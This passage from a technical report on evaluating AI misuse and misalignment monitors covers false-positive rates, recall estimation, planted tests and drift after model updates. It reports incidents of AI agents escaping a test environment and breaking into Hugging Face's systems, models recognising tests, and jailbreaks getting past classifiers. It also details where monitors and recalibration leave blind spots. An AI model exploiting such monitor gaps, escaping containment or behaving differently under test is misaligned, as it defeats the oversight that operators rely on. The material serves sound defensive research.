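These vulnerability rates cannot be converted into recall, because many attempts fail when the guarded model refuses on its own or answers badly, and a working method may take many attempts to develop. A separate test on about 7,000 stored red-team exchanges comes closer to measuring recall. With thresholds set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, the best probe let about 1.4% of the attacks succeed. Its recall would be about 98.6% if all the exchanges contained a harmful answer, and lower if some did not.

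The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifiers did, even though each monitor flagged 0.1% of WildChat. Monitors with the same flag rate on general traffic can therefore have different FPRs on scientific requests.

### Harmful cases hidden in the calibration data

The share of traffic that a monitor flags includes its correct alarms. With base rate b,

flag rate = (1 − b) × FPR + b × recall ≈ FPR + b × recall

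If one exchange in 10,000 really sought help with weapons and the final system caught 90% of them, true positives would account for 0.009 percentage points of its 0.05% flag rate. The FPR would then be 0.041%. If harmful exchanges were four times as common, with the same recall, the FPR would be 0.014%. In practice the flag rate is an upper limit on the FPR, so an operator who reports it as the FPR is being cautious.

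The confusion does more damage when an operator uses unlabelled traffic to set a threshold. Suppose the operator assumes that all the traffic is benign and sets the equal-spread monitor to flag 0.1% of it.

| Harmful cases in the calibration data | True FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 43% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 0.08% | 40% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.036% | 32% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.001% | 10% |

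Harmful cases use up part of the alarm budget, which raises the threshold. In the bottom row, even a perfect monitor would have 10% recall, because 1% of the traffic is harmful and only 0.1% may raise an alarm. The effect is negligible when the harmful share of traffic is far smaller than the share allowed to raise an alarm. An operator who does not know the base rate cannot tell in advance which row applies.

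The operator needs to label only the cases with the highest scores, because these determine the threshold. With 100,000 calibration cases and a 0.1% budget, the rank method described earlier places the threshold at the 84th-highest benign score. A reviewer can start with the highest score, discard harmful cases and stop at the 84th benign one. If one case in 500 is harmful, this takes about 165 reviews with the equal-spread monitor, or 14 hours at five minutes each. Harmful cases further down can stay in the data, since their only effect is that the data contain about 99,800 benign cases instead of 100,000.

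This correction depends on accurate reviewers. If a reviewer mistakes a security engineer's harmless session for an attack, they remove a case that should have kept the threshold higher. The threshold would then be too low, and the monitor would go on flagging such engineers after the operator believed the problem was solved.

### What a review of flagged cases can measure

The data company Snowflake has published a review of this kind for a monitor that checks its employees' sessions with AI agents for cyber misuse. Reviewers examined 610 flagged sessions, comparing the original request with the agent's actions, any evidence of authorisation and the outcome.

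| Reviewers' finding | Sessions |
|---|---|
| Confirmed detection | 21 |
| Candidate detection | 2 |
| More context needed | 26 |
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 |

Precision is 3.4% (95% interval 2.3% to 5.2%) if only the confirmed detections count, and would be 8.0% if all 28 unresolved sessions were real detections. Uncertainty about the labels therefore matters more than sampling error, and reviewing more sessions to the same standard would not remove it.

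At least 92% of the flagged sessions were authorised work. The FPR can't be calculated from this figure alone, because it also depends on how many benign sessions raised no alarm. For example, 561 false alarms would be an FPR of about 0.56% among 100,000 benign sessions and 0.056% among a million. Recall is also unknown, because the sample contains only sessions that the monitor flagged. Snowflake warns against treating these results as production accuracy for the same reason, and because the reviewers used a conservative standard.

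Most of the false alarms came from work whose commands alone look like an attack, such as defensive security reviews and permission checks. Snowflake found that the model's confidence was a poor substitute for knowing who had authorised what. Giving the same transcripts to a more accurate model might therefore help little, while adding a record of each user's permissions could remove many false alarms at the same threshold.

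Snowflake also keeps model errors and malformed outputs visible as failures instead of counting them as benign. If a monitor fails to score 5% of harmful sessions and the software treats a missing score as a pass, recall cannot exceed 95%. A test that drops failed cases without reporting them would not show this loss.

Reviewers may also be unable to tell whether an exchange would have become harmful if a monitor stopped it halfway. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* similarly says that safeguards that block an AI agent's actions limit what the company can learn about how the model would behave without them. A shadow deployment leaves complete cases to review but offers no protection while it runs.

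### Why random review rarely finds the missed cases

To estimate recall directly, the operator also has to find harmful cases that raised no alarm. In the earlier example, a service handles 10 million cases a day, ten of them harmful, and its monitor catches five. The other five are among the 9.99 million unflagged cases. If reviewers examine 100,000 of these at random, they will find 0.05 missed cases on average, and 95% of the time they will find none. At five minutes per case, the review will take about 8,300 hours.

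If reviewers sample 100,000 of 10 million unflagged cases at random and find no misses, recall could still be very low. By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is 0.003%, or about 300 missed cases. If the monitor caught five cases, its recall could be as low as 1.6%. If it missed only five, reviewers would have to examine about 4.5 million unflagged cases for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

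Random review works well where harm is common. If 9% of the messages in a system of AI agents were harmful, a random sample of 1,000 would include about 90 harmful ones. If the monitor had flagged 45 of those, its estimated recall would be 50%, with a 95% interval of 40% to 60%. The same precision would take about 90,000 reviews if one message in a thousand were harmful, and about 90 million if one in a million were.

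Collecting traffic for longer helps only if review capacity grows with the traffic. A month's traffic at the service contains about 150 missed cases, compared with five in a day's, but a random sample of 100,000 unflagged cases from that month still contains only 0.05 missed cases on average.

### Reviewing unflagged cases by score

A better plan is to review more of the cases with moderate suspicion scores. In stratified sampling, the operator divides traffic into groups by score and reviews a different share of each. The operator then weights each harmful case found to account for the unreviewed cases in its group.

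| Group | Cases | Reviewed | Harmful cases found | Estimated harmful cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10,000 | 10,000 | 5 | 5 |
| Next-highest scores | 100,000 | 10,000 | 1 | 10 |
| All others | 9,890,000 | 10,000 | 0 | 0 |

The estimated total is 15 harmful cases, of which the monitor caught five, so estimated recall is 33%. Finding one case more or fewer among the next-highest scores would change this estimate substantially. If reviewers had found none there, it would be 100%, and if they had found two, it would be 20%. Even if that group contains ten harmful cases, reviewers who examine a tenth of it have a 35% chance of finding none.

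The lowest-scoring group causes a much larger problem. Finding no harmful cases in 10,000 reviews is compatible with a rate of 0.03%, which would mean nearly 3,000 missed cases in a group of 9.89 million and recall of about 0.2%. Reviewers have seen one missed case, so recall is at most five in six, or 83%. After 30,000 reviews, the operator knows only that recall is probably between 0.2% and 83%.

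To show that the lowest group contains no more than ten harmful cases, the operator would have to review roughly 2.5 million of its cases and find none harmful. The existing data support a narrower claim, that the monitor caught between 9% and 83% of the harmful cases among the 110,000 with the highest scores, at 95% confidence. Reviewing more of the cases with the next-highest scores would narrow this range quickly, but the estimate would still exclude any attack that the monitor scores as entirely ordinary.

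Importance sampling extends this idea by giving every case its own chance of review, usually a higher one for a higher score. If π is the chance that case i receives a review, the estimate is

estimated harmful cases = Σ 1/πᵢ, over the harmful cases that reviewers find

The estimate is correct on average if every case has some chance of review. Its variance is small when harmful cases are likely to be reviewed, and very large when some of them have only a tiny chance. In the stratified example, each case in the lowest group has a one in 989 chance of review. A single harmful case found there would count as 989 harmful cases and cut estimated recall from 33% to 0.5%.

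The method directs reviewers away from the cases the monitor got most badly wrong, which makes misses harder to measure. Using a different monitor's scores to set each case's chance of review can help, as long as that monitor does not make the same mistakes.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applies importance sampling to a different problem, estimating the probability that a model gives a harmful output to a particular query. In that setting, a researcher can generate outputs from a distribution chosen to make harmful ones more common, then correct the estimate for that choice. A monitor's operator cannot generate more real attacks this way, so importance sampling can only change which existing user cases reviewers examine.

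Some reviewer mistakes also affect the estimate much more than others. One benign case mislabelled as harmful in the lowest group would also count as 989 misses, so a second reviewer should check any harmful finding there. Reviewers can also overlook harm. Suppose they recognise every harmful case the monitor flags, because the flag helps them see where to look, but only half of the unflagged ones. The estimate of ten misses should then be 20, and recall would be 20% instead of 33%.

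Mohl and colleagues used scanners to look for faults in tests of AI agents, and found some that human reviewers would have struggled to find without help. Their reviewers could see the scanners' output while labelling the final test set. This probably made the labels more accurate, but it may also make recall look higher than it is, because the output helps reviewers most with the faults that a scanner found.

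### Using a second monitor as the reviewer

Software can review far more unflagged cases than people can. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers that monitor the company's own agents: activation probes, then a language-model reviewer, an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and finally a person. OpenAI also sends the language-model reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.

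The same sampling would be quite informative for the service with 10 million cases a day. Over 30 days, its monitor catches 150 harmful cases and misses 150. A random 5% of the unflagged cases would contain seven or eight of the missed ones. If the second monitor found eight, each would count as 20, for an estimate of 160 misses. The 95% interval would be about 70 to 315, which corresponds to recall between 32% and 68%. The second monitor would have to examine about 15 million cases.

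It also needs a very low FPR of its own. At 0.1%, it would raise about 500 false alarms a day on the sampled traffic, compared with one real finding every four days. OpenAI's later layers can presumably clear most of these false alarms before they reach a person, but they would also dismiss some real findings.

The result is the first monitor's recall relative to the second, because the calculation leaves out cases that both monitors miss. If the language model recognised only half of the cases that the probes missed, the operator would find about four, estimate 80 misses and report a recall of 65%, when the true figure is 50%.

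As in a cascade, it helps if the two monitors differ in type. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on jailbreak attempts, their probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. But all three were trained on the same kind of data, so an attack unlike anything in that data could still get past all of them.

NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI sends some of its most sensitive activity, namely frontier training runs and internal traffic from its coding agent Codex, straight to the language-model reviewer, bypassing the probes. That increases protection, but the random 5% then gives no estimate of what the reviewer misses. OpenAI also audits current internal traffic, which can provide such an estimate if the audit includes cases the reviewer cleared.

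Published catches are not enough to estimate recall. Diario TI describes an incident in September 2026 in which a model reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. OpenAI's monitors detected it within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. This is good evidence that the response works quickly after an alarm, but it adds only one case to the numerator of recall and leaves the number of missed incidents unknown. OpenAI acknowledges in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may miss misbehaviour.

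### Planted test cases

An operator can plant harmful cases with known labels instead of searching for misses. If the monitor catches 120 of 200 planted cases at its normal threshold, recall on them is 60%, with an interval of 53% to 67%. This interval is much narrower than the one from 30,000 reviews of live traffic, but it applies only to harmful cases that resemble the planted ones.

If only half of real harmful cases resemble the planted set, and the monitor catches 60% of those, its overall recall could be anywhere from 30% to 80%, because its recall on the other half could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Planting different kinds of cases would narrow this range if they matched something real attackers do, but planting more of the same kinds would not.

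A fixed set of attack prompts can't measure how people learn to get past a monitor, as Anthropic's 2025 results illustrate. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts, the classifiers cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%, stopping about 95% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Anthropic then opened a version to the public for a week without changing the classifiers. Nobody got answers to all eight test questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. One of them used a single method that Anthropic considered universal.

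The public test was also easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Planted cases can therefore underestimate recall as well as overestimate it. The earlier results for Anthropic's coding-agent monitor, which caught 94% of synthetic data thefts and 83% of real overstepping, point towards overestimation, although data theft and overstepping are also different kinds of behaviour.

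When the monitored system is an AI agent, it may notice that a planted situation is artificial. OpenAI reports that models are getting better at spotting inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that seem designed as tests. It also found that models with high rates of "metagaming", roughly reasoning about what a test is looking for, respected warnings more often in production than in comparable tests. One might have expected the reverse, with models behaving better when they suspect a test. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in production. If monitors follow the same pattern, planted cases may rank two monitors correctly but give the wrong recall for both.

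Replaying a recorded incident tests monitors on more realistic behaviour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Diario TI, OpenAI later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with its current monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents had breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had greatly expanded its monitoring because of this incident, so the replay tests the monitors on a case that influenced their design. It also covers only one incident, and catching one of one is compatible with a recall as low as 5%.

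The original failure occurred because OpenAI had not been running its misalignment monitors on those evaluations. A test that plants cases only where a monitor already runs cannot reveal such gaps in coverage. If 90% of harmful cases occur where the monitor runs and it catches 60% of those, the operator's overall recall is 54%. Planting cases throughout the company's systems, including places nobody has thought to monitor, would measure this overall recall.

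Real alarms also allow a partial check on whether planted cases are realistic. In the example service, reviewers would confirm about 150 real catches in a month, and the operator can compare the monitor's scores for these with its scores for the planted cases it caught. If the planted cases score far above the threshold while the real ones mostly score just above it, many real cases probably score just below it, which would make recall on live traffic lower than the planted test suggests. Similar scores are only weak evidence that the planted cases are realistic, because a group of attacks that always scores below the threshold would not appear among the catches.

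## How changes in benign behaviour after deployment shift the false-positive rate

A threshold set correctly at launch can produce a false-positive rate (FPR) several times too high a few months later, because users bring new kinds of work or the developer updates the model. Such drift usually multiplies the FPR by more when the intended FPR is lower. In published tests, one probe's FPR rose from 1% to 15% after a model update, and another's rose from 1% to 82% when prompts became very long. Counting alarms will often reveal a large change, but an increase in attacks also produces more alarms, so someone has to review them before the operator moves the threshold.

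### Why very low rates change most

Suppose benign scores follow a standard normal distribution and the threshold is t. If every benign score rises by δ, the FPR becomes

new FPR = 1 − Φ(t − δ)

The table gives the result if the mean rises by half a standard deviation. The last column instead shows the growth if the mean stays the same and the standard deviation increases by 10%.

| Original FPR | FPR after the rise | Growth | Growth if the spread increases by 10% |
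|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 12.6% | 2.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 1% | 3.4% | 3.4 times | 1.7 times |
| 0.1% | 0.48% | 4.8 times | 2.5 times |
| 0.01% | 0.064% | 6.4 times | 3.6 times |
| 0.001% | 0.0083% | 8.3 times | 5.3 times |

If benign scores are normally distributed, a small rise in them increases the lowest FPRs by the largest factor, because the farther the threshold is into the tail, the more cases lie just below it relative to the number above. If the tail is exponential, the rise multiplies every low FPR by the same factor. If the tail is heavier than exponential, the lowest FPRs increase by the smallest factor.

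A small group of new users, like the security engineers in an earlier example, can greatly raise a low FPR whatever the shape of the score distribution. If 1% of traffic starts coming from people whose harmless cases the monitor flags 10% of the time, an FPR of 0.1% roughly doubles, but an FPR of 5% hardly changes.

Harmful scores may move with benign ones. If both rise by half a standard deviation, the equal-spread monitor from the earlier sections catches 62% of harmful cases instead of 43%, at an FPR of 0.48%. If both fall by the same amount, the FPR drops to about 0.02% and recall to 25%. The AUROC is 0.98 before the shift and after either one, because the ranking of the cases does not change.

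### The assumption that drift breaks

A certified threshold's guarantee holds only if the calibration cases and the new cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that nobody could tell from their statistics which came first. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* states this condition for its own guarantees. When the condition fails, a larger calibration set does not help, because it only makes the FPR estimate for the old traffic more precise.

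The overall false-positive rate can change even if the scores for each type of case stay the same. Suppose a monitor flags 0.05% of harmless chat messages and 0.5% of harmless agent sessions. If agent sessions grow from 1% to 20% of harmless traffic, the overall false-positive rate rises from 0.05% to 0.14%.

Statisticians can correct for such a change by giving more weight to the types of calibration case that have become more common. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends this idea to a broad class of error rates. The correction is valid only if the mix of inputs has changed but the relation between an input and its correct label has not. Weighting also reduces the effective sample size. In the example, each agent session in the calibration set gets a weight of 20 and each chat message about 0.8, so 10,000 calibration cases have an effective sample size of about 2,150, which is too small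 to certify a rate of 0.1%. Weighting cannot represent a kind of work that is absent from the calibration set.

### Tests on later data

Designers of malware detectors faced drift early because new programs appear every day. In 2016, Berlin and Saxe proposed a time-lagged test, in which the tester cuts a detector off from updates for about 100 days, then runs it on files that first appeared during that time. The detector's makers cannot have already put those files on a list of known good or bad programs. The delay also gives other security companies time to work out which files are malicious, so the labels are more reliable. Berlin and Saxe also wanted testers to report the FPR separately for categories such as business software and free downloads, so that a buyer could weight the rates to match the mix on its own network. Reweighting would account for a change in the mix, like the growth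 in agent sessions above, but not for a change within a category.

Later researchers turned the idea into general rules. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) credits the TESSERACT framework with defining the conditions for a fair test over time and a metric for performance across a whole deployment period. But results still depend on which date separates the training data from the test data, an effect that *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) calls "temporal luck". The proposed remedy is to average over many dates. In one comparison, two Android malware detectors averaged 0.72 and 0.70, with standard deviations across dates of 0.06 and 0.10, so a single date could easily have reversed their order. These metrics usually average F1 or a similar score, which does not show the FPR at a fixed threshold.

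Benign behaviour does not always change much. *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps spanning more than a decade, includes a test of a classifier that missed 1.5% of malware from 2013 and 2014 but 64% of malware from 2018 to 2025. Its FPR stayed low and stable, which the researchers think is because harmless apps behaved more consistently over the years than malware did. An operator who tracked only false alarms would not have noticed the fall in recall.

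The opposite happened with the radio detector in *Sequential RF Fingerprinting for AIS* (2026), which was designed to recognise ships by the peculiarities of their radio transmitters and raise an alarm for unknown ones. A threshold set for 5% false alarms gave 20.9% when reused at least ten days later. The study could not measure lower rates reliably, because even at 1% the estimate would have rested on about five false alarms.

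New tasks can also resemble harmful ones much more closely than the old tasks did. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) took five probes with AUROCs of at least 0.996 on their original kind of data and applied them, with unchanged thresholds, to 70 harmless prompts that were each closely matched to a harmful one. Depending on the probe, 48 to 69 of the 70 scored above the threshold. Changing the threshold can correct a shift in scores, but not a loss of separation between harmless and harmful prompts. AUROC on the matched pairs was only 0.70 to 0.86, so even new thresholds chosen with labels from those pairs left substantial error.

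### Long contexts and the Gemini probes

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, then tested what happens when inputs become much longer. They trained the probes on short prompts and some multi-turn conversations, because training on very long prompts cost 22 times as much.

The benign test data included short coding requests from real users, cybersecurity questions that look like attacks but are harmless, and harmless conversations about security. To make the long prompts, the researchers added whole code repositories to coding requests from the first group, which raised the average length above 900,000 tokens. The attacks included short and long requests, conversations that gradually become malicious, and jailbreaks.

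They chose each threshold to minimise a weighted average of error rates on separate validation data. The false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, the missed-attack rate 5, and the false-alarm rate on harmless security questions 2. The validation data contained no long prompts, so the thresholds had to work on prompts longer than any used to choose them.

| Monitor | FPR, short prompts | FPR, long prompts | Long attacks missed |
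|---|---|---|---|
| MultiMax probe, 20 heads | 1.12% | 82.14% | 0% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.01% | 13.55% | 1.7% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 1.23% | 3.0% |
| Attention probe | 0.3% | 0% | 87.9% |
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 0.6% | 1.17% | 1.3% |

The results depend mostly on how a probe combines the scores of individual tokens. A MultiMax probe takes the highest value for each of its heads, so a million tokens give it many more chances of a high score than a thousand do, just as alarms add up over a long session. A probe that averages over the whole prompt can miss a short malicious request, because the request hardly affects the average of a million tokens. The attention probe had no false alarms on long prompts but missed seven eighths of the long attacks, so a stable or falling FPR is not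 evidence that a monitor still works.

The selected probe averages its scores over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token affects it less, but a malicious passage still stands out. Its false-positive rate rose from 0.7% to 1.23% on the long benign set, but that set had only 812 prompts, so the increase rests on ten false alarms. If the true rate were still 0.7%, ten or more false alarms would occur about 6% of the time.

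Kramár and colleagues first tried a weight of 1 for misses instead of 5, which led to higher thresholds. With that weight, the selected type of probe had an FPR of 0.21% on short prompts and 0.37% (three false alarms out of 812) on long ones, and it missed 10% of long attacks instead of 3%. Even with no false alarms, 812 prompts would have been too few to show that the FPR on long prompts was below about 0.37%.

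This matters more to an operator if very long prompts are common. If they made up 1% of benign traffic, the MultiMax probe's overall FPR would rise from 1.1% to 1.9%, while the selected probe's would hardly change.

### Updates to the monitored model

Probes score a model's activations, so a change to the model can alter the scores of the same prompts. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information and refusals in two models, with two and seven billion parameters. Duan then applied twelve kinds of update to the models and tested the unchanged probes. Repeating this across several layers and training samples gave 2,520 comparisons.

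Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of comparisons. Fine-tuning lowered it by that much in 43% to 54% of comparisons and left about one probe in seven with an AUROC below 0.70.

Recall at low false-positive rates fell more than the change in AUROC suggested. Across all updates, the median fall for the high-stakes probes was 0.014 in AUROC and 12 percentage points in recall at 1% FPR. For the harmful-request probes, the median falls were 0.024 and 10 points. The recall figures are imprecise because each test set had at most about 150 benign cases, so a 1% FPR allows at most one false alarm. They also assume that the operator finds the threshold that gives a 1% FPR on the updated model.

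In a later study, *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested what happens if the operator leaves the threshold unchanged. They set thresholds for a 1% FPR on probes for harmful prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. Their main results cover 18 comparisons from 16 updates, two of which were tested on two datasets. The FPR at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one, while AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The table shows six of the comparisons.

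| Update | Growth of a 1% FPR | Growth of a 5% FPR | Recall at the 1% threshold | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat version | 17 times | 5.2 times | 40% to 79% | 0.917 to 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to chat version | 6.8 times | 3.0 times | 41% to 68% | 0.920 to 0.921 |
| OLMo 2 7B, first fine-tuning stage | 5.9 times | 3.7 times | 71% to 90% | 0.973 to 0.976 |
| Llama 3 8B chat to Llama 3.1 8B chat | 2.3 times | 1.6 times | 77% to 84% | 0.981 to 0.981 |
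| OLMo 2 7B, last fine-tuning stage | 1.1 times | 1.0 times | 83% to 84% | 0.986 to 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 | 0.06 times | 0.11 times | 74% to 37% | 0.978 to 0.973 |

In all ten comparisons where the FPR at the 1% threshold at least doubled, the FPR at the 5% threshold grew by a smaller factor, as expected if scores are normally distributed. In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12% at the 1% threshold and reached roughly 26% at the 5% threshold. If benign scores were normal before and after the update, these two results imply that the FPR at a threshold set for 0.1% rose to about 7%. This extrapolation is rough, but it suggests that a single update could make a monitor with a very low false-positive budget unusable.

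The last row is more dangerous, because the monitor would seem to have improved. False alarms almost disappeared, and recall halved.

Turning a base model into a chat model is a bigger change than most operators will make after deployment. Among nine updates to later versions or training stages, the false-positive rate at least doubled after two and fell sharply after one. Some of these updates also changed the format of the model's input, so the new weights may not be the only cause.

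Model updates are easier to handle than new users, because the operator can run the stored calibration prompts through the new model before releasing it. Shire and Kim found that changes in the mean and standard deviation of benign scores accounted for most of the change in FPR. A check based on those two numbers detected 92% of the cases in which the FPR had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC, and it correctly cleared 90% of the other cases. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored prompts brought the average FPR back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target.

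Recalibrating these probes is inexpensive because they score prompts, which stay the same when the model changes. To recalibrate a monitor of responses or agent sessions, the operator needs new output from the new model, and running the 2,995 agent sessions needed to certify a 0.1% false-positive rate could be expensive.

Another possible repair is to translate the new activations back into the old ones. Duan fitted such a translation on unlabelled prompts and repaired all 111 probes that needed it. However, Duan counted a probe as repaired if it regained half its lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is a lenient standard for a monitor. When Shire and Kim tried the same approach with one fitting method, the FPR was still too high or too low by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case. Another fitting method did better but still often failed. An operator who repairs a probe this way therefore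 has to reset the threshold as well.

### Updates to the monitor

Retraining a monitor changes its scores, so the old threshold can't be assumed to give the same false-positive rate. An operator that retrains its own monitor can recalibrate the threshold before release. The risk of missing a shift is greater when a prompted monitor runs on another company's model, which may change without notice.

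The FPR can change abruptly when a monitor's scores are coarse. In the earlier example of a monitor that rates suspicion from 0 to 10, the FPR would jump from 0.02% to 0.62% if a new version of the monitor's model gave a 10 to every case that used to score 9. Scoring a fixed set of benign cases every day would reveal such a change within a day, and since the cases stay the same, any change in their scores must come from the monitor.

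### Detecting drift from the number of alarms

A firm that monitors 10,000 agent sessions a day at an FPR of 0.1% expects 10 false alarms a day. If alarms are independent, the daily count follows a Poisson distribution, and chance alone will produce 20 or more on about one day in 290. A single day with 20 alarms therefore suggests that the FPR has risen but does not prove it.

The next table uses a stricter limit, which fewer than one in 1,000 windows would reach by chance. The strength of the evidence depends only on the expected number of alarms in the window, so a firm that expects one alarm a day needs ten times as many days as a firm that expects ten.

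| Expected alarms | Days at 10 a day | Days at 1 a day | Limit | Chance of reaching it if the rate has doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 22 | 36% |
| 20 | 2 | 20 | 36 | 76% |
| 30 | 3 | 30 | 49 | 93% |

Detecting a doubling of the false-positive rate takes two or three days at 10 false alarms a day and most of a month at one a day. Detecting a 50% increase requires about 100 expected false alarms, which takes ten days at the higher volume and more than three months at the lower. A service with 10,000 false alarms a day could detect a 5% increase within a day.

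These detection times hold only if the operator knows the normal rate well and alarms are independent. If alarms tend to come in groups of five from the same user, 10 alarms a day contain only about as much information as two, and detecting a doubling takes 10 to 15 days. Counting users with at least one alarm removes most of this problem. A lower limit on the alarm rate is also useful, because a sudden drop may mean that recall has fallen, as it did in the Mistral update.

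General-purpose drift detectors compare the whole distribution of recent data with an earlier one, so they can easily miss a change in the tail, which makes up very little of the data. Asadi tested how well such detectors recognise a window of data in which 2% of cases are of a new kind. The best of eight standard methods had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.86 for Asadi's own. In the earlier example, a new group making up only 1% of cases was enough to double the FPR. Asadi's method also cannot detect a change in the mix of familiar cases.

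Drift detectors also raise unnecessary alerts. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that several common detectors often raised alerts when nothing had changed, and that one did so almost constantly with fewer than about 200 cases per batch. When Shire and Kim tried a standard test of whether two sets of scores differ, it raised an alert for almost half of the model updates that had left the FPR roughly unchanged.

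### Telling drift from an increase in attacks

More alarms can mean that harmless users are behaving differently or that more people are attacking. Reviewers can usually tell which after examining a few cases. If attacks have doubled the number of alarms, about half of the alarms should now be real. Ten alarms picked at random would then have about a one in 1,000 chance of all being false, so an hour of review is normally enough. The review takes longer if reviewers can't determine whether a user had permission for what they did.

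Counts are much less sensitive to attacks than to drift, because attacks are rare. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a related signal. They attached probes to a safety classifier to estimate when its verdicts were wrong, and counted the suspected errors. They then added ten unfamiliar categories of harmful material to the traffic, one at a time, raising each category's share steadily from zero to 30%. The system detected all ten, but the median detection came only after the new material had reached 11.5% of traffic and roughly 400 such items had gone through. At a base rate of one in a million, such a signal would never detect the attacks.

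### Recalibrating on recent traffic

The obvious remedy is to set a new threshold using recent benign cases. For the ship detector, resetting the threshold on the first quarter of the later recordings cut the false-alarm rate from 20.9% to 5.3%, close to the 5% target. Using only the first tenth cut the rate to 2.2%, but the detector then caught 71% of unknown ships instead of 89%.

To certify a new threshold at a false-positive rate (FPR) of at most 0.1%, an operator needs at least 2,995 fresh benign cases, and about 15,700 to avoid losing much recall. An operator with 1,000 sessions a day would take between three and 16 days to collect them. If behaviour changes during that time, the threshold is out of date when the operator starts using it. A shorter collection period follows changes more closely, but the operator must then accept a higher FPR or less certainty about it.

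Recalibration can also hide an attack. Suppose a service with 10 million cases a day uses the equal-spread monitor and resets its threshold every week to flag 0.1% of recent traffic, and attacks then rise from ten a day to 20,000. At the old threshold, the monitor would raise about 18,500 alarms a day, of which about 8,500 would be real. After the reset, it would raise 10,000, of which about 6,400 would be real. The alarm count would return to its usual level, but the monitor would miss about 2,100 more attacks a day than at the old threshold.

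The operator can prevent this by having reviewers remove harmful cases from the top of the new calibration data, as described in the previous section. Sandoval and Topcu's system has a similar safeguard. After an alert, it obtains labels for a sample of the new traffic and accepts an update only if recall and wrongly blocked cases stay close to their earlier levels on separate labelled data. Within a fixed budget for labels, this worked in 79 of 100 simulated episodes, and the other 21 would have required retraining the classifier.

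### Separate thresholds for each type of traffic

If the operator sets separate thresholds for chat messages, agent sessions and very long prompts, a change in the mix no longer pushes the overall FPR above the budget. In the earlier example, agent sessions could grow to any share of traffic and the rate would stay within 0.1%. Separate thresholds also prevent long prompts from using up the alarm budget for other traffic.

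An operator who sets a separate threshold for each type of session needs a separate calibration set for each one. At a firm with 1,000 sessions a day, collecting 2,995 cases of a type that makes up 1% of sessions would take 300 days. The operator can merge rare types, but then a change in the mix within the merged group can raise the FPR again.

Recall will also differ between types of traffic. Harmless security work tends to get high scores, so holding it to the same FPR requires a higher threshold, which misses more attacks by the users most able to carry them out. If attackers can choose how their traffic is classified, for example by padding a prompt with code, they will choose the type with the lowest recall.

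### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Online methods adjust the threshold after every case instead of recalibrating from time to time. Atarmla (2026), in *The Price of Self-Calibration*, analyses a simple version:

new threshold = old threshold + η × (alarm − α)

Here "alarm" is 1 if the case raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, α is the target alarm rate, and η sets the step size. Each alarm raises the threshold a little, and each case without one lowers it by a much smaller amount. As long as the threshold stays bounded, the long-run alarm rate equals α no matter how the scores change.

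The rule holds the alarm rate steady whatever causes the alarms, so it adapts to attacks as readily as to harmless drift. Atarmla proves that if all scores rise permanently by δ, the monitor raises only about δ/η extra alarms in total before returning to its usual rate. With η at 0.05 standard deviations, a rise of half a standard deviation produces about ten extra alarms. If scores rise gradually by c per case, the alarm rate increases by c/η. For a firm with 10,000 cases a day, a rise of a full standard deviation over a month would add less than one alarm a day, too small an increase to notice.

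Better statistics cannot fully solve this problem. Suppose that harmless drift can move scores up or down by as much as v a day, and that the operator wants no alerts about it. If an attack raises scores by 2v a day while harmless drift lowers them by v, the net rise is v a day, which harmless drift alone could also produce. Atarmla shows that no test can reliably detect such an attack from the scores alone, however long it runs. This is a worst case, and real drift may seldom hide an attack so completely.

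Labels provide the missing information, but it matters which cases are labelled. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) examines systems that release a language model's output only if it seems reliable enough. A fixed threshold and an adaptive one both exceeded the permitted error rate in 14 of 16 transfers to new datasets. A third method stayed within the limit in all 16, but it needs a correctness label for every output, including those it withheld. The paper proves that no method can guarantee the limit under arbitrary drift if it gets labels only for the outputs it releases.

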